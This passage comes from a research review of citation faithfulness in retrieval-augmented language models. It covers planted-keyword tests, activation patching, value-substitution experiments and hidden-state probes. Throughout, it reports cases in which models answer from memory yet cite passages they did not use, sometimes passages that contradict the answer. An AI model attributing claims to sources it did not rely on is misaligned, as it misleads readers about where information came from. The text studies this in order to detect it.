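In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites the article on Ledger. When they append "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites that summary, although the Ledger article is still in the prompt.

The moved citation shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites. It doesn't show that the model failed to use the Ledger article the first time. The model could have taken the name from that article in both runs and changed only the citation, or it could have produced the name from memory both times. A citation that stays the same doesn't prove that the model used the passage either, since a model that answers from memory may still be good at finding the passage that agrees with its answer.

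Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based datasets. But they measured the share of citations that four planted words can attract. The share of original citations that the model added after answering from memory could be higher or lower.

Even the new citation is open to interpretation, because the planted words are in the passage and the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages. Whether the citation is wrong depends on which words the program plants. For the sentence about the opening year, it would plant "The Eiffel Tower opened", which leaves out the year, so citing the operator's notice for 1889 would be wrong. If the planted words had included the year, the notice would have supported the claim. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often each case occurs. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, where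 models may attend to them more.

### How a model decides to cite

The experiments in which van Dort and Heuss (June 2026) copied activations between runs, a technique called activation patching, suggest why matching words have this effect. In one prompt, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. A second prompt replaces the document with a similar sentence about something else. Once the model has written the answer, they measure how strongly it prefers an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. The score for each copied activation is

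$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the scores of the two tokens. A result of 1 means that the copied activation fully restores the preference for citing.

One important position was the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activation at that word could restore or remove the citation, even though the question is the same in both prompts. The activation apparently encodes whether the document mentioned the same name. Attention heads and feed-forward layers in the middle of the network then pass this information to the end of the answer.

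Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names, a shallow shortcut. Their design can't fully establish this, because the relevant document shares a name with the question and the irrelevant one doesn't. A model that carefully checked whether the document answered the question would also have to match the name first. For a question about Uganda's capital, adding a document about Uganda that doesn't mention the capital would help separate the two explanations.

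Their other experiments give better evidence that citing is partly separate from answering. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and had little effect on answer accuracy. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may still share components. The patching also covers only one model, with one document per prompt. FACTUM, a classifier that uses a model's internals at each citation, doesn't resolve this question because its labels record whether the cited passage supports the claim, not whether the model used it.

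### Changing the fact in every passage

The other test from Wallat and colleagues is to change the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused* (November 2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge do this by value substitution:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value in every passage and every passage title.
3. Ask the question again.
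4. If the model gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, count it as coming from memory. Discard the case if it gives neither.

In the tower example, Passage 1 might now say that the tower opened in 1892. If the model still writes 1889, the claim counts as remembered. The table gives the results on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need longer answers.

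| Model | Decided claims | Kept the remembered value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models generally kept more remembered values, but Llama 3.1 8B kept more than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. The models also cited sources for these values. The four largest did so for 89% to 100% of remembered claims, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages. For instance, when the edited passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5 7B gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of those passages.

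Leaving even one copy of the original value in place can invalidate the test. An early version changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could take the original year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this lowered the rate of apparent recall from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The rate also depends on how implausible the false value is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the rate was 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 8.5% for the 14B model. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it was 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so they describe the result as resistance to contradicting evidence. The small changes give the fairest estimate. Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised the rate for the 7B model, from 5.4% with none to 12.6%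 with four.

Between 19% and 24% of cases were discarded because the answer contained neither the false value from the passages nor the value from the model's memory, and these cases may differ from the rest. In another 140 cases, Qwen2.5 14B's answer contained both values and an objection that the source looked wrong. The table counts these answers as coming from the passages, and leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators who judged 120 of its answers tended to treat such objections as a sign of memory, which accounts for most of their disagreements with the automatic labels.

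*MemoReason* (2026) makes a broader change, replacing the people, companies and dates in a factual text with fictitious ones. When models answered questions about the fictitious version incorrectly, they rarely gave the answer from the original text. Models may be less likely to answer from memory when the names that would prompt recall are also gone. However, *MemoReason* tests reasoning over a text, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

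### Can a detector find the remembered claims?

Value substitution requires a second answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues looked for signals that take less computation. An entailment checker was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.452 to 0.553 across the six models. Three other checkers did little better. The researchers call this failure structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written.

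This argument is right for ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain the result, because the checker was given the edited passages. None of the 35 remembered claims from Qwen2.5 7B cited a passage that contained the remembered value, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages cited one that contained their value. A good support checker should have separated the two groups easily, but the remembered claims had a higher average entailment score (0.329 compared with 0.214). These checkers evidently failed to detect a changed number. A better checker would probably identify remembered claims when the passages are edited, but not when they are correct.

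The context contrast at the disputed value did best, with the average AUROC of 0.79 mentioned earlier. In practice, however, the disputed value isn't known in advance. When the method scored every number in the answer and used the most suspicious one, its AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. ContextCite, which they ran only on that model, scored 0.507. Their explanation is that removing a passage reduces support for every possible value at once, and the model can often still produce the same value from another passage or from memory.

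For five of the six models, probability and entropy measured with the passages in the prompt also did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from the rest. A monitor for these models therefore needs more than these two measurements from the generator's normal run.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) also uses passages that contradict what a model learned in training, but uses them to test methods that highlight influential words. Across five models, integrated gradients, a common gradient method, revealed little about whether the model had used a passage or which one it had used. A method based on selected attention heads did best. All the methods became less accurate as the context grew, and when the context contained two passages, each method favoured one position over the other.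 The study doesn't test MIRAGE's gradient, which compares two candidate tokens, but its results are a reason to test MIRAGE in the same way.

### When flagging a claim pays

The cost rule for a monitor's threshold also applies to a system that marks claims as "probably from memory". If missing such a claim costs $c$ times as much as a false mark, marking pays only if the share of correct marks, $p$, satisfies

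$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

No model in *Cited but Unused* reached the 50% precision needed when the two errors are equally harmful, because remembered claims are too rare for a detector of this quality. The best precision was 45%, for Qwen2.5 14B, so 100 marks would be right about 45 claims and wrongly cast doubt on 55.

Treating the two errors as equally harmful is probably too strict, though. A missed claim misleads the reader about its source, while a false mark only prompts the reader to check a sound citation. If a miss is three times as harmful, 25% precision is enough. At that ratio, the best policy reduced total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5 14B, but by at most 7% for the other models, and not at all for three of them.

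### Knowing the year and using memory

The detector also has the problem described earlier with "1889". Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the disputed values without any passages. In the substitution test, it kept 29 of these and followed the edited passage for the other 191. It kept six of the 205 values it couldn't produce alone. Marking every value the model knows would catch 29 of the 35 remembered claims, but 87% of the marks would be wrong. Among the known values, the AUROC of the contrast fell to 0.651.

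The small contrast for "1889" could arise because an attention head copied the year from Passage 1, or because the model recalled the year from its parameters and then found a passage to cite. Both processes could produce the same sentence and citation.

Changing the year in Passage 1 to 1892 makes the passage disagree with the model's memory. Value substitution therefore shows which source the model follows when they conflict, but it can't establish which one the model used for the original sentence. If the model now writes 1892, it prefers the passage in a conflict, although it may have relied on memory when the two agreed. If it still writes 1889, it may have read the passage both times and rejected the new date as wrong.

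This resembles the example with two copies of the operator's notice, where removing either one had almost no effect. For a well-known fact, the model's memory acts as the second copy, and removing passages cannot delete it. The passage and the model's memory may also both have contributed to "1889", in which case it has no single source.

### Adding the passages to memory

Trinh and colleagues (July 2026) create this second copy deliberately by fine-tuning models on some of the passages. In the tower example, training the model on the operator's notice would make the closing date a memorized fact, like 1889. The gap for the "3" in "3 May" might then fall from 3.81 to about 0.05, even though Passage 2 would support the date just as well.

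The dataset contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages, three from the fine-tuning text and three from text the fine-tuning left out. Without any passages, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 76.6% after, so it had learned from the text. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between each method's two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56. Scores from the three methods based on the answer's probability also shifted downwards.

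Trinh and colleagues regard these changes as a fault, because a passage that helps to answer the question should keep its score. They are right if the score measures support, but a measure of use should fall if the model now relies on its weights instead of the passage. A low score could therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model no longer needs it.

They also adapted the methods to label each passage as acting through the context or through the weights, but accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. This result is limited evidence about whether the methods detect use, because the correct label depends on whether the passage was in the fine-tuning text, and a model can still use a passage in its context that it saw in training. The labelling rules also tend to assign low-scoring passages to the weights, which would include irrelevant passages.

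Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) had more success with hidden states in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They compared the states with and without a Wikipedia passage to predict whether the passage was old enough to have been in the training data. AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. They say these predictions don't certify which source an individual answer used.

### A probe for memory or context

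Abbas and colleagues tested only signals from the model's output probabilities, and they note that attention or hidden states might contain more information. Brink, Boer and Ulmer had already trained a hidden-state probe to classify whether an output relies on the model's memory or on the context, in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (February 2026).

Each of their training examples gives the model only one source for the answer. They take a name from a Wikipedia passage, such as Henry III in a text about the Battle of Evesham, and use three prompts to test whether the model can produce it from memory. If it can, they delete the name from the passage so that memory is the only source. Otherwise they leave the name in, and the passage is the only source. The model then completes a sentence that calls for the name, and a logistic regression classifies a weighted average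 of its hidden states across layers.

For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this probe reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. A slightly more complex version reached at most 0.96. Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some but not most of the result.

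However, in the training data, the model takes the name from the passage exactly when the passage contains it. The probe could therefore have learned to detect whether the passage contains the answer rather than whether the model took it from there. Brink and colleagues tested for simple versions of this shortcut. When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages, the probe correctly attributed 92% of the answers to memory. Accuracy fell to 72.4% when the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's words, so matching words affect the probe, but it doesn't rely only on them.

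The answer "1889" could come from either the passage or the model's memory. In such cases the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe detects more than whether the model knows the fact. That is reasonable, because a probe that detected only knowledge would have attributed these answers to memory. But a probe that detected only whether the answer was in the context would also have chosen the context, and there is no independent record of which source the model used. *Cited but Unused* reports a similar figure: Qwen2.5 7B followed the edited passage for 87% of the values it knew. The similarity fits a general preference for the passage, but the two studies used different questions, so it doesn't confirm the probe's attribution of any particular answer.

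The probe also reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts containing a false statement that contradicted the model's memory. The labels are more reliable here because the answer shows whether the model used the prompt or its memory, but these prompts again cover only cases where the two conflict.

The probe results therefore only partly answer Abbas and colleagues. They show that hidden states differ between using a passage and using memory when only one source is available, and that some of this difference carries over to conflicts. Neither study shows that the probe can identify the source when the passage and memory agree. A useful next experiment would test whether the probe, run on the original answers containing the 220 known values, predicts which 29 the model keeps after the passages change. If it beat the contrast's AUROC of 0.651, hidden states would provide information beyond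 what the model has memorized, although the labels would still come from conflicts between the passage and memory.
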